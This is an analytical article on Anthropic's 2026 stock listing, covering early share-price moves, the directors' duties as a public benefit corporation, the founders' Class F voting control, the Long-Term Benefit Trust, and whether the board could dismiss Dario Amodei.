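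Still, Anthropic has had other ways to defend itself. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Relations are also less hostile than the insults suggest. Amodei was at the White House with Trump and other AI executives in late September, and one of Anthropic's directors, Chris Liddell, worked in Trump's first administration. Relations may have started to improve before Huang's troubles began.

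### Reading the share price

Olson points out that Anthropic's shares fell on Monday 23 November while technology stocks rallied on Huang's return. She concedes that investors may just have been choosing between companies that build AI infrastructure, such as Nvidia, and companies that sell AI tools.

There are more ordinary explanations too. It was only Anthropic's third day of trading, and anyone who had bought at $83 had good reason to take a profit after the stock closed at $97. Fund managers who suddenly wanted Nvidia again may have sold their newest holding to pay for it. The next day Anthropic and Nvidia fell together, and on Wednesday evening Anthropic rose along with other AI companies, which doesn't fit a simple rule that what helps Huang hurts Anthropic.

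The strong first day doesn't fit such a rule either, although Huang was out at the time and US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. The 17% gain is measured from the offer price, but Anthropic's shares fell about 13% between the open and the close.

24/7 Wall St. blames the drop below the offer price on cheaper open-weight models. Those models were already available before the listing, when investors were willing to pay more than Anthropic had planned to ask. They can explain the drop only if Huang's return made them a bigger threat, which is the point in dispute.

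Several Silicon Valley investors told Olson that Huang's return may not matter much for Anthropic. If it helps China's open-weight models, they said, it will add to a mid-level AI market that is already a commodity business. Anthropic could still thrive if customers such as drug discovery companies, militaries and finance firms keep paying for its best models.

The evidence on demand is mixed, and all of it predates Huang's return. Patience cites an October survey of 1,684 people who make corporate technology decisions. The share of companies using Anthropic had risen to 68%, from 61% in July, but the balance of those planning to spend more on it had fallen, most sharply among technology companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considers slow by Anthropic's standards. The investors also list militaries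 among the customers, which complicates their argument. Militaries can buy only what their governments allow, so part of the premium market depends on the relationship that Olson wants Amodei to repair.

### What the company owes its stockholders

Olson's "duty to shareholders" applies to Anthropic's directors, but it is only part of their duty because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors have to weigh that purpose, and the interests of the people the company affects, against stockholders' financial interests.

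Delaware law gives directors a lot of room to strike that balance, much as the business judgment rule does for other decisions. Informed directors with no personal interest in the outcome breach their duty only if they make a decision no sensible person would approve. Directors who refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance would be well within that limit. Directors who softened Anthropic's position because they decided the quarrel was no longer worth continuing would probably be within it too.

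A lawsuit is easy to start. OpenAI's stockholders need a 2% stake to sue over the balance, but at a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough. At the offer price that was about 24,000 Anthropic shares, a trivial holding for a fund. Winning would be much harder, partly because Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", a passage quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story.

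Ordinary stockholders can't vote the directors out either. Olson's third step still holds as a claim about money, because Anthropic is under pressure to please investors when it needs capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal form could cause some investors to discount the stock, and a lower price makes it more expensive to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing brought in more, and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. With that much cash, Anthropic can ignore a bad month in the market, but its commitments mean it can't go many years ignoring investors.

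### Who elects the directors

Unlike Huang and Altman, Anthropic's founders as a group have voting control over most matters. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
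| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Stockholders elect the other three, but the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders decide who gets them. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three, and Daniela also chairs the board. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

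According to Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, so together they have a majority of the votes with about a tenth of the stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share would still keep its 50.1% of the votes.

But no founder controls that share alone, because a majority of the seven has to agree on how to use it. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of public shareholders. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, who can control Meta alone, Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three co-founders. Founders leave the arrangement if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and the others can expel one for cause. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

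### The trust and how to override it

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that someone other than investors would choose most of the company's directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

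The prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so they would not decide whether to release a new model. They give advice and choose directors. When the company set up the trust, the charter also entitled them to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, says the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed.

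The rules for overriding the trust are also unclear. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects descriptions by lawyers and by Anthropic that say a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The post's concern is that the trust's power to choose directors is worth little if investors can rewrite the trust whenever they dislike what it does.

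In early October loops found no such override in the company's charter. The charter required the trust's agreement even to convert its share into ordinary stock, so loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the full prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why employees have a class of stock that votes on only a few matters. The two readings together suggest that the listing moved some of the power to override the trust from investors to people who work at Anthropic, though the prospectus doesn't say so.

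### Could this board dismiss Amodei?

On paper, the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust are a majority of the board and could dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three. If they were too timid to do so, the trustees could replace them. At Nvidia, only stockholders could have replaced the directors, and they would have had to organize a vote.

In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. A chief executive would normally stay out of a vote on his own dismissal, so the trust's directors could still have won, but a board that might need to dismiss its chief executive should fill the seat. Unlike Huang and Altman, who lost their board seats along with their jobs, Amodei would remain a director after losing his job, because only a stockholder vote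 can remove him from the board, and the founders control that vote.

If four of Anthropic's seven founders wanted Amodei back and most of the staff agreed, they could vote to overrule the trust and then replace the directors who had dismissed him, assuming Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly. OpenAI's employees had no such legal right in 2023 and had to threaten to leave for Microsoft before the directors gave way. No one has tried Anthropic's procedure, and much would depend on the size of the employee vote required.

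Employees could also use the old methods. Many own Anthropic shares, and rivals would gladly hire them. The company also depends on partners that have no votes, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%.

The directors would also need someone to run the company. OpenAI's board was so short of candidates in November 2023 that it turned to Anthropic. Reuters and The Information reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined both. Sutskever confirmed in his 2025 testimony that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic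 raised practical obstacles.

Anthropic's board would have better candidates within the company to replace Dario Amodei, since Daniela Amodei is already president and the other founders know the business. But Daniela is his sister, and all seven founders left OpenAI together. Losing one of them might mean losing several, so the company may depend on a group much as Nvidia depends on Huang. A dismissal would most likely last if the co-founders supported it and be reversed if they didn't. This forecast is based on the distribution of votes and on what happened at OpenAI, where a co-founder voted to dismiss Altman and changed his mind in three days.

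Commentators disagree about the structure, and often have mixed views themselves. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees, and noted that the founders helped to pick the first ones. The founders' involvement could preserve the company's mission or compromise the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it may be better suited to judging a chief executive's candor than to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

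Critics of founder control can also point to Anthropic's exemption from some of Nasdaq's usual rules. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, would be the natural person to object if family loyalty interfered with governance.

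The structure is better protected against the pressures of 2026. The trustees own no stock, so a falling share price would hurt them less than it hurts most directors. Investors couldn't vote out the directors the trust elects. After most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any campaign to replace the whole board.

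A president could still pressure the directors, and in Anthropic's case he might want them to remove the chief executive. Trump tried to force out Intel's chief executive, and he has far more reason to dislike Amodei. The founders' votes would then protect Amodei from the White House, and they might also protect him from a board that had stopped believing him.
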